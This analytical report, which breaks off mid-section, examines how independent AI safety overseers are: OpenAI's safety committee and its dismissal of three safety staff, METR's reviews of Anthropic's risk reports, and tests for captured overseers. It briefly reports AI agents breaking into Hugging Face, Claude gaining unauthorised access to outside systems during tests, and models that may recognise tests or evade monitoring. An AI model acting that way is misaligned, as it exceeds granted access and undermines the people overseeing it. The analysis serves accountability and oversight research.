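OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around 1 October 2026. A week later, the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety at the company. Few other public documents show an AI company's employees addressing its overseers directly. How much the letter reveals about these bodies depends partly on each one's powers, but OpenAI's description of its structure covers only the Safety and Security Committee.

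### The Safety and Security Committee

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells OpenAI's products. The nonprofit's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first, Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors who led the committee, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee that September. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee also gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations of new models and to delay a launch until OpenAI dealt with its concerns. By September 2026, it had the final say on new model releases, according to a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article (Сизов, 2026).

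Outside evaluators lack this power, but it covers only part of the danger. Mills (2026) points out in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside AI companies have not necessarily had much safety testing before staff use them. The committee's remit extends beyond launches. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the committee as governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, but does not specify whether it can halt a model's training or internal use.

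The committee is only partly independent of the company. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it decided that every Foundation director would also sit on the company's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who would attend as a non-voting observer. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* listed Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman among the committee's members in 2024, and all three were still Foundation directors at the reorganisation. If they remain on the committee, they also help govern the company whose launches they may have to stop. OpenAI justified the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance. Directors who sit on both boards may also learn more about the company than an outsider would.

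The two organisations also have financial ties. After the reorganisation, the Foundation held 26% of the company's shares, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A delayed launch that cut the company's value by 5% would have cost the Foundation about $6.5 billion on paper. OpenAI presents this link as a strength because the nonprofit will have more resources if the company does well, but financial auditors would call it a self-interest threat.

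*Our structure* does not mention any duty to publish the committee's decisions or reasons. According to Сизов's article, Kolter had made no public comment on that summer's safety incidents by 11 September, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views. These accounts describe no case in which the committee blocked a launch that management wanted. 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model that autumn and that Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had not met the company's safety standards. Because managers supported this delay, it does not show whether the committee could impose one on them.

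The best evidence of independence on the committee is its newest member, Paul Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed in September 2026. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on evaluating AI models for the US government. Like Kolter, he is only an observer on the company's board. The Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said he would keep his government job but recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

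In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano, the new member, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, stressing that these were subjective estimates. A company that wanted only compliant overseers would be unlikely to choose someone who says this in public. However, he wrote the statement before taking part in any of the committee's decisions, and a company can gain credibility from a critic whom other members can outvote. He also said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. He wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee gives outsiders little they can verify.

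### The advisory group and the council

Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the internal Safety Advisory Group consisted of OpenAI leaders and recommended which safeguards a model needed. Senior management could reject its recommendations, so the group could not block a launch by itself. The Safety and Security Committee oversaw management's decisions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the group's role may have changed since.

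The Mission Advisory Council is more obscure. The dismissed employees addressed their letter to it, but did not explain who appoints its members, whether it can block anything or whether it publishes its advice. *Our structure* does not mention it. The council is not the same as OpenAI's mission alignment team, whose seven employees the company moved to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

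Outsiders can struggle to establish even whether an internal safety team exists. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. The newspaper and the company may have meant different things by "disbanded", but OpenAI's employees would at least have known who still did the work and whom those people reported to.

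### The dismissals

Two of the dismissed employees, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly broke its policies on handling information. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News) quotes a statement of 9 October in which the company said it had reached this conclusion after "a thorough investigation". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

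OpenAI gave no public details of the violations, so the only specific accounts come from the people it dismissed. The table draws on their social media posts and their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which Korbak, Wang and Balesni published on 8 October.

| Former employee | Reason for the dismissal, by their account | Their response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was the way he had communicated with METR | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, so talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
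| Wang | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email | She had permission to use the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |
| Balesni | He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests | He was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. He removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and kept his managers informed |

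The sharpest disagreement is about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says its policies were, while Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation was without precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both could be partly right, since OpenAI may have had a clear general rule about confidential information but not yet decided how it applied to outside investigators, who needed such information to do their work.

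Much of the dispute should be checkable. Dated copies of the policies would show what the rules were when Korbak spoke to METR. Wang's request to the IT department and her message to the executive should have left records, as should Balesni's contact with board members, with whom he says he coordinated his work. The Safety and Security Committee is well placed to ask for this evidence, but some of its members may have been among the directors Balesni consulted, in which case they would be judging a dispute in which they were also witnesses.

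### Fear and unclear rules

The letter says that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated them, had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". It argues that everyone at OpenAI must guess what is allowed if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now get someone fired. The letter asks the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

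Part of their complaint is that they had no chance to reply to a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They say nobody at OpenAI ever raised it with them. They also deny leaking information to a news site that reported in September on concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They say the leak harmed their own work, because they were trying to get companies to agree on limits to AI designs that are hard to monitor.

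The letter is second-hand evidence of fear among OpenAI's staff. The writers no longer worked at the company, did not say how many former colleagues they had heard from, and had their own reputations to defend. But they wrote that until the week of the dismissals they could disagree openly and draw on outside experts, and they counted the company's work with external auditors that summer among its proudest achievements. This praise makes it less likely that they only wanted to damage OpenAI.

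The letter does not accuse the three oversight bodies of serving management. Its writers might have appealed to these bodies because they still had some trust in them, or because a letter to official bodies would attract more attention. If trust was the reason, the dismissals had damaged the writers' trust in management more than their trust in the oversight bodies.

The Associated Press story that ABC News ran on 9 October includes OpenAI's response to the letter but no reply from the bodies the letter addressed. They might have stayed silent to protect the privacy of those involved, or looked into the matter without announcing it. Outsiders can't distinguish a confidential inquiry from no inquiry, but current employees might be able to if investigators had questioned them or their colleagues.

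The letter's writers feared, among other things, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting auditors' access. This had not happened by mid-November. On 16 November the company announced that METR would be one of four groups to examine its models and safeguards from the inside, along with Goodfire, Transluce and Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, talking to employees and publishing findings, all of which can affect an evaluator's independence. OpenAI had promised such access before the dismissals, so the announcement does not show that the letter changed the company's plans.

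### When staff put pressure on executives

In spring 2026, some employees had successfully challenged OpenAI's leaders over the company's links with Leading the Future, a political fundraising group to which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million. One employee told Transformer, a news site about AI, that staff had pressed the head of global affairs about it at a tense meeting in May. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the company published a post on 1 June distancing itself from the group. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, gives a similar account based on internal messages.

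Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 employees have also taken a public position on safety by signing a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Hundreds of people probably wouldn't sign if they all expected to lose their jobs for it, although signing with hundreds of others is much safer than objecting alone.

These cases are evidence that some people at OpenAI dare to speak. But distancing the company from a political group was probably a smaller concession for management than cancelling a product would have been. The dispute over political money also came months before the dismissals, so it cannot show whether staff became more cautious afterwards. Employees won that dispute by pressing executives directly, and the reports do not credit any of the oversight bodies with the result. An employee might reasonably have concluded that collective pressure works without thinking any better of the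 committees.

### Accounts from current and former staff

Mills's Axios report of 24 November 2026 relied on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Others believed the problems could be fixed.

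OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and cited a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

This is stronger evidence than the letter in one respect, because a single grievance is unlikely to explain so many accounts. But we can't estimate from it how widespread the distrust is. Mills's sources included people outside the companies, and even if 25 of them had been employees, they would have been one in 400 of a combined workforce of, say, 10,000. Unnamed sources also risk less, so frightened people can speak, but their motives are harder to check. The report concerns trust in executives and confidence in the models, not trust in oversight bodies. An employee could think that executives are reckless and that the Safety and Security Committee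 will restrain them.

David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for three and a half years, criticised the company under his own name as he left. 630 KHOW reported that, in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he called OpenAI's culture "broken" and argued that AI companies should have safety standards as strict as those of nuclear power plants. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage.

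Robinson criticised how carefully the company handled its technology, while the dismissed employees praised its culture of open debate. These judgements are compatible, because staff may be free to object in a company that takes too many risks anyway. As in the experiments on voice, being heard is different from having influence, and a survey that asked employees only whether they could speak up would miss this difference.

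### Surveys of AI workers

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a widely repeated figure from October 2026, that 82% of AI workers had stayed silent on safety concerns, and traces it to a study by a firm called Movchan Agency. The study asked more broadly about concerns over safety, capability or accuracy that workers had kept to themselves in an internal meeting because raising them felt professionally risky. Someone who had once let a colleague's optimistic accuracy figure pass would count towards the 82%.

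Readers can therefore identify the survey's sponsor and question, but they also need to know its sample to interpret the percentage. "AI workers" could mean researchers at OpenAI or people who add chatbots to shopping websites. Without knowing how many people Movchan Agency surveyed, how it found them and where they worked, readers cannot apply its figure to the leading developers. The reasons respondents gave are plausible, with 42% citing fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity, but these percentages have the same problem, so the reasons are better treated as questions for a sounder survey than as findings.

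The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, designed a more suitable survey. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what concerns they might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist for raising them. Staff can also book a confidential interview. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. To exclude impostors, AIWI recruits through channels that give some indication of where people work and includes questions about the industry that only insiders should be able to answer.

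In June 2026 AIWI was still inviting responses to its survey and had not yet published the report it promised. Employees choose whether to take part, so those with a complaint may be more likely to answer. They do not have to name their employer, and AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies. The survey may therefore reveal common obstacles to speaking up, but not whether OpenAI's staff trust their overseers more than Anthropic's staff trust theirs.

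AIWI also has to persuade people to trust its own procedure. It promises on its website that the survey collects no metadata, but says elsewhere on the site that it monitors metadata on how people complete it. This may be careless wording, since some monitoring is needed to detect fake responses. Still, the employees who most fear exposure are the most likely to notice the contradiction and abandon the survey, which would make the results look better than the truth.

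In 2016, before the crashes, Boeing surveyed a known workforce of delegated staff and asked them specific questions about pressure. The sources on OpenAI include nothing comparable, and most date from a few months of public turmoil.

### Whistleblowing policies on paper and in use

A published whistleblowing policy is a visible procedure meant to let staff report what an overseer has missed. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after insiders complained that its non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such reports. According to Transformer's late 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic was about to follow.

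Transformer found OpenAI's policy too general about the protection it offers. The company's legal team runs the reporting channels and would also have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute. OpenAI can dismiss most of its employees at any time, and a dismissed employee could lose valuable future payouts. The policy gives employees somewhere to report, but cautious employees may want to know how the company treated people who reported before them.

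Companies could answer that question by publishing statistics on how many reports they receive, how they respond and whether the employees who reported stay at the company. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, calls this "Level 2 transparency". OpenAI had not committed to it by late 2025. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels*, a review of seven leading developers, found wide differences in what staff could report, how well the companies protected them from retaliation and how independently reports were reviewed. But it covers only what companies disclose about their channels, so it cannot show how well the channels work.

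Employees have said very little in public about using these channels. Korbak and colleagues do not mention filing a formal whistleblowing report. The nearest example is Wang's account of telling an executive about the email she had opened and asking the IT department, for the second time, to remove her access. If her account is complete, OpenAI dismissed someone partly over a mistake she had reported herself, and other employees would have good reason to hide similar mistakes. If OpenAI had found other serious violations, as its reference to a pattern implies, they would have less reason to do so. Employees who do not know which account is right may well believe the first and hide their mistakes.

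A journalist writing in Transformer, who has worked with many whistleblowers, says almost all of them tried an official internal channel and failed before they approached the press or legislators. This suggests that people rarely go public first. It does not show that internal channels usually fail, because someone whose complaint succeeded would have had no reason to contact a journalist.

Laws can protect employees even where a company's policy is weak. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires more transparency from leading AI developers and extends whistleblower protection to more of their staff. Transformer notes that the law defines employees more narrowly than an earlier bill the governor vetoed, and sets a higher threshold for protected disclosures. A researcher who thinks a safety committee has become too lenient, but has no evidence of a serious danger,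 might not be protected for saying so.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who criticise a company in public differ from their colleagues. Some have already left or lost their jobs, so they risk less, and they may want to justify their departure. Others had stronger views to begin with. Those who stay may do so because they trust the company, hope to improve it from within, or need the work.

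A simple calculation shows how misleading the visible critics can be as a guide to the rest. Let *c* be the share of staff who distrust the company's oversight and *a* the chance that one of them says so publicly. Then:

Public critics as a share of all staff = *c* × *a*

Neither a burst of public criticism nor a quiet period reveals much about how most employees feel, because the number of critics also depends on how willing people are to speak. As an invented example, if 10% of staff distrust the oversight and 5% of those speak out, the public hears from 5 critics per 1,000 employees. If a controversial dismissal then raises distrust to 40% but frightens people, so that only 0.5% of those who distrust the oversight speak out, the public hears from only 2 critics per 1,000.

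Equity makes employees' silence harder to interpret. Current and former employees and investors together held 47% of OpenAI's shares at the 2025 reorganisation, but the company does not say how much belonged to employees. Someone with unvested shares could lose them by speaking out, which would make distrust look rarer than it is. Owning shares may also affect what employees believe, since it is more comfortable to think that a committee is doing its job than that one's savings depend on recklessness. Former employees who have kept their shares could lose money by criticising the company, which makes their criticism somewhat more credible.

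Even if most employees distrusted OpenAI's oversight, that would not prove capture. Mills reports that researchers have no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. An employee might therefore lose confidence in every safeguard, including a fully independent committee. Others may distrust a committee because they dislike its rulings, just as people in the experiments rated a procedure as less fair when they lost.

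Employees' trust in the committee would not prove that it is independent either. Staff who admire Christiano may trust it because he joined, before his presence has affected any of its decisions. To show that the company had captured the committee, an employee would need to know of a specific event, such as a launch that the committee wanted to stop but approved under pressure, or a warning that managers kept from it. The employees quoted in these accounts describe dismissals, executives and dangerous models, but none describes what happened when the committee and the company disagreed.

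## An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

Any disagreements between OpenAI and its safety committee have stayed private, but METR has published some of its disagreements with Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assesses the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The three METR researchers had read an internal version of the risk report, so they could compare the public evidence with some of what Anthropic had withheld.

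### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covered models up to 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

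Anthropic supported the rating with eight claims. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do serious harm unnoticed. It also thought a model was very unlikely to have severe misalignment that was pervasive (present in most situations) but undiscovered. Anthropic thought its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model's misalignment was known or limited to certain situations, but were only "somewhat likely" to do so if it was pervasive and undiscovered. Another claim was that the company had considered enough of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

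The process looked thorough. Anthropic listed the main weaknesses of its own argument, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. It described its monitoring in an appendix and even included its own model Claude's review of the assessment.

### What METR saw and concluded

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had more access a year earlier for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts and its own internal review, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. In March 2026, METR (2026) also reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw five passages missing from the public version and assessed whether Anthropic had good reason to remove them.

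In October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But Jurkovic and colleagues reached this view mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also came to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

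The reason for the agreement matters because a limit on capability lasts only until the next, more capable model. As a simplification, let *c* be the chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, *m* the chance that such a model is misaligned enough to try, and *f* the chance that the safeguards then fail. Then:

Risk = *c* × *m* × *f*

The table compares two people who agree on today's risk for different reasons. All the figures are invented, and neither Anthropic nor METR published estimates of this kind.

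| What the person relies on | *c* | *m* | *f* | Risk today | Risk if *c* rises to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly alignment and safeguards | 20% | 5% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Mostly limited capability | 0.5% | 40% | 50% | 0.1% | 16% |

They match for the current model but differ by a factor of 40 for a much more capable one. Better alignment or safeguards could narrow that difference, but someone would first have to show that they work.

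METR's agreement was also about models that Anthropic had by mid-July. On 1 September, seven weeks before the review came out, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Why a correct rating proves little about the method

If the risk was low, a method that always rated risk as "low" would also have been right. To tell whether a method works, people need to know how it performs when the risk is high.

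Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous. A good method identifies nine of them and a poor method only one, and neither flags a safe model as dangerous. If the good method rates a model as low-risk, the chance that it is dangerous is 1 in 91, or about 1%. With the poor method, the chance is 9 in 99, or about 9%, barely below the 10% chance before any rating. But both methods rate all 90 safe models correctly, so a correct rating of one safe model cannot show which method produced it.

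Anthropic did cite its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, which is closer to testing difficult cases. From this evidence it concluded only that undiscovered, pervasive misalignment was "somewhat unlikely".

In May 2026, METR had already accepted a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it, in its review of a different part of Anthropic's previous report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged later, including its own tests and the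 lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

A search that looks complete can also miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Having to assemble records for METR thus exposed the gap before METR had made any finding.

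### What the public documents could reveal

Someone with only the public report could still have found reasons for caution. Anthropic had raised its risk rating and said that its safeguards against the worst kind of misalignment were only somewhat likely to work. It also admitted serious lapses, which a company that wanted only to look good would probably have left out. According to The Next Web, for example, filters meant to stop models from helping build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months.

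But such a reader could not have known that the withheld examples made the monitoring look weaker. The report had a section on the scope of its redactions, so readers could tell that some evidence was missing, but not whether it would have reassured or worried them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave a favourable judgement on the condition that Anthropic had not silently omitted the worst.

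A company can mislead outsiders about its monitoring even if it withholds evidence for honest reasons. Details of what the monitoring missed could help a person or a model evade it, while details of what it caught are often safer to publish. If the company publishes only the safer evidence, its monitoring will look better than it is. Outsiders can partly correct for this bias if a reviewer tells them whether the withheld evidence makes the monitoring look better or worse, as METR did in October.

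The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was not false, but it hid how close the estimate was to two.

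METR saw the private version of the risk report and much other internal data before publishing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in November 2026. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

METR published a broader assessment of the speed-up the same day, but much less of its evidence reached the public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, Brinsa reports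 that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, replied to this assessment but not to the October review. According to Brinsa, McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up.

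Secrecy harms readers more when experts have no agreed way to measure the risk. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims about this that anyone can cleanly verify. It therefore objects to making safety standards depend on judgements that outsiders cannot examine. A financial auditor can keep a client's accounts private and still apply public rules to them, but METR has no comparable rules for deciding whether a model is misaligned. A reader who cannot see METR's evidence therefore cannot predict what another competent reviewer would have concluded. Anthropic employees with access to the internal report can at least check whether METR described it fairly.

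### How independent METR is

Anthropic chose METR as a reviewer and controls what it can see. The company's rights over what METR published varied between the two organisations' agreements.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR worked from | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of Mythos 5.1 tests, September | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version |
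| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Could redact it or veto publication |
| Assessment of research speed-up, November | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything in October. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after the company commented on a draft, but they write that none of their conclusions changed. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not censor the review, since the company could easily contradict a false account. It is weaker evidence that the veto had no effect, because reviewers may soften a sentence before the company sees it, perhaps without noticing.

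Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, under new terms that took effect that month. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic could no longer veto the team's published conclusions. But Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can therefore publish a harsh conclusion but may be unable to include the evidence for it.

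Gyges (2026) makes the harshest published criticism of METR's independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has.

METR does not accept cash from AI companies for its evaluations, so it lacks the most obvious incentive the auditors in Gujarat had. But it does accept free use of the companies' models for research, which Gyges estimates is worth millions of dollars. METR could not pay salaries with this access, but losing it would make much of its research harder. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR later separated, and more recently it financed a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges admits having no proof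 that Coefficient intended the RAND money for METR. A donor whose grant passes through another organisation has less control over the recipient than a client has over its auditor, though METR may still prefer not to upset people who could fund it again.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. These ties could affect METR's judgement in more than one way. People who worry about losing control of AI may look harder for signs of it than an accountant would, but they may also give too much credit to a company whose leaders share that worry.

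Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, so Anthropic controls the practical conditions of the team's work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges points out that a bank cannot send its supervisors away. Anthropic can end METR's access, though it would have to explain why after such a public commitment. METR also works with other developers, so losing access to one would not end its work.

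METR has about 35 employees, by Gyges's account, and Anthropic has thousands. With a staff that small, even completely independent reviewers would have to choose a few things to examine and trust the company about the rest.

### What METR's criticism is worth as evidence

METR's October criticism is some evidence of its independence, especially the disclosure that the private evidence on monitoring was less reassuring. Its conduct in May is also some evidence. Anthropic planned to change its report in response to METR's comments, so METR wrote an updated review. But METR published both reviews and told readers to rely on the original, which preserved a record of the faults it had first found.

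A company could still invite criticism for show. It gains credibility when it lets a reviewer find fault with its methods, and it loses little if the reviewer endorses its conclusion. A heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the October review as "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". Someone who remembers only the second half would think METR had vouched for the company.

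Anthropic's leaders may sincerely want criticism. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if nobody harshly criticised a company of Anthropic's size. It would be unfair to treat a reviewer's praise as proof that it has been captured and its criticism as proof that the criticism was staged, because then nothing the reviewer did could count in its favour.

A better guide to a reviewer's independence is how much the criticism could harm the company. A complaint about the size of a survey does almost no harm. METR's view that Anthropic's models might have crossed an early warning threshold is more damaging because it casts doubt on what the company had told the public about its own limits, so it is stronger evidence of independence than the October criticism of methods.

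The most damaging finding for Anthropic would be that a model it wanted to use or release was too dangerous. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in its 2025 review and again in May, October and November 2026. METR may have been right every time, but these reviews cannot show whether it would publish the opposite conclusion, or what Anthropic would do if it did.

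## How to test whether an AI overseer is captured

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic, but an independent reviewer might have done so as well as a captured one. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs facts that would probably differ between them, preferably from a source that neither the overseer nor the company controls.

### What gives an ethics office power

An overseer inside a company can't restrain it without some power over its decisions. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) examines how outsiders can tell whether an AI company's ethics office has such power. Its main example is an advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 to consider hard issues such as facial recognition. Google dissolved the council nine days later after criticism of its membership, but Biddle and colleagues argue that it would have been powerless anyway,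 because its unpaid outside members would have met four times a year and given advice that Google's research teams could ignore.

Drawing on a 1971 theory of power within organisations, they hold that an office has power if, and only if, it meets three conditions to some degree:

- It helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, for example about how a design choice will affect the public.
- The organisation can't easily replace it, usually because its staff have rare expertise.
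- It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other units and that closing it would quickly disrupt the organisation's main business.

An investigator can apply the centrality condition by working out what would stop if the office closed. If a company can't release a model without its safety committee's approval, closing the committee would stop launches until the company changed its rules. Several technology companies have closed ethics offices with no apparent disruption, which Biddle and colleagues count as evidence that those offices were not central. They think pressure from customers, governments, major investors or hard-to-replace staff could give an office power but is difficult to sustain.

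An office can be powerful without being independent. Biddle and colleagues describe a "co-opted" office that makes researchers obtain consent from their subjects but also uses its power to cover up misconduct. A powerful office may also have too few staff for the company's size, or let projects skip review when a deadline is close. Checking the three conditions can therefore reveal an empty office but not a captured one. A captured office may do more harm because it can suppress complaints as well as ignore them.

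Biddle and colleagues suggest detecting such problems by asking about the office's budget, its members' pay, who can dismiss them and whether staff may criticise the company. They acknowledge this part of their framework needs more work. They argue that a company that advertises its ethics office has a duty to answer such questions in good faith, and that a refusal is some evidence that the office is only for show. They also treat favourable information from the company as good reason to believe the office is genuine, but a captured office could supply plenty of it.

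### Six tests

The table lists tests for an overseer whose procedures are in order.

| Test | What to measure | Who could measure it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment, pay and dismissal | Who can hire, renew and remove the overseer, and how much of its income comes from the company | Anyone with access to its contracts and accounts | Contracts omit friendships and hopes of a job, and a dependent overseer can still be honest |
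| Access without consent | Whether the overseer can get records that the company wants to withhold, and how often the company refuses | A regulator, using the overseer's log of requests | The company can hide records, and the overseer may never use its powers |
| Costly decisions | Launches that the overseer blocked, delayed or changed against managers' wishes | An investigator with the minutes and the company's earlier plans | Decisions are few, and managers may drop a bad proposal before anyone can block it |
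| Re-checks | How many of a random sample of approved files contain a serious error | A second evaluator that neither the company nor the overseer chose | Evaluators may lack an agreed standard or share a blind spot |
| Direction of errors | Whether the overseer's mistakes favour the company | The second evaluator | Honest mistakes may lean the same way |
| Trust gap | How far employees and the public trust the overseer | An independent survey team | Employees may be afraid, loyal or few in number |

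The tests of appointment and access measure how easily a company could capture its overseer, while the other four check for signs that it already has.

### Appointment, pay and dismissal

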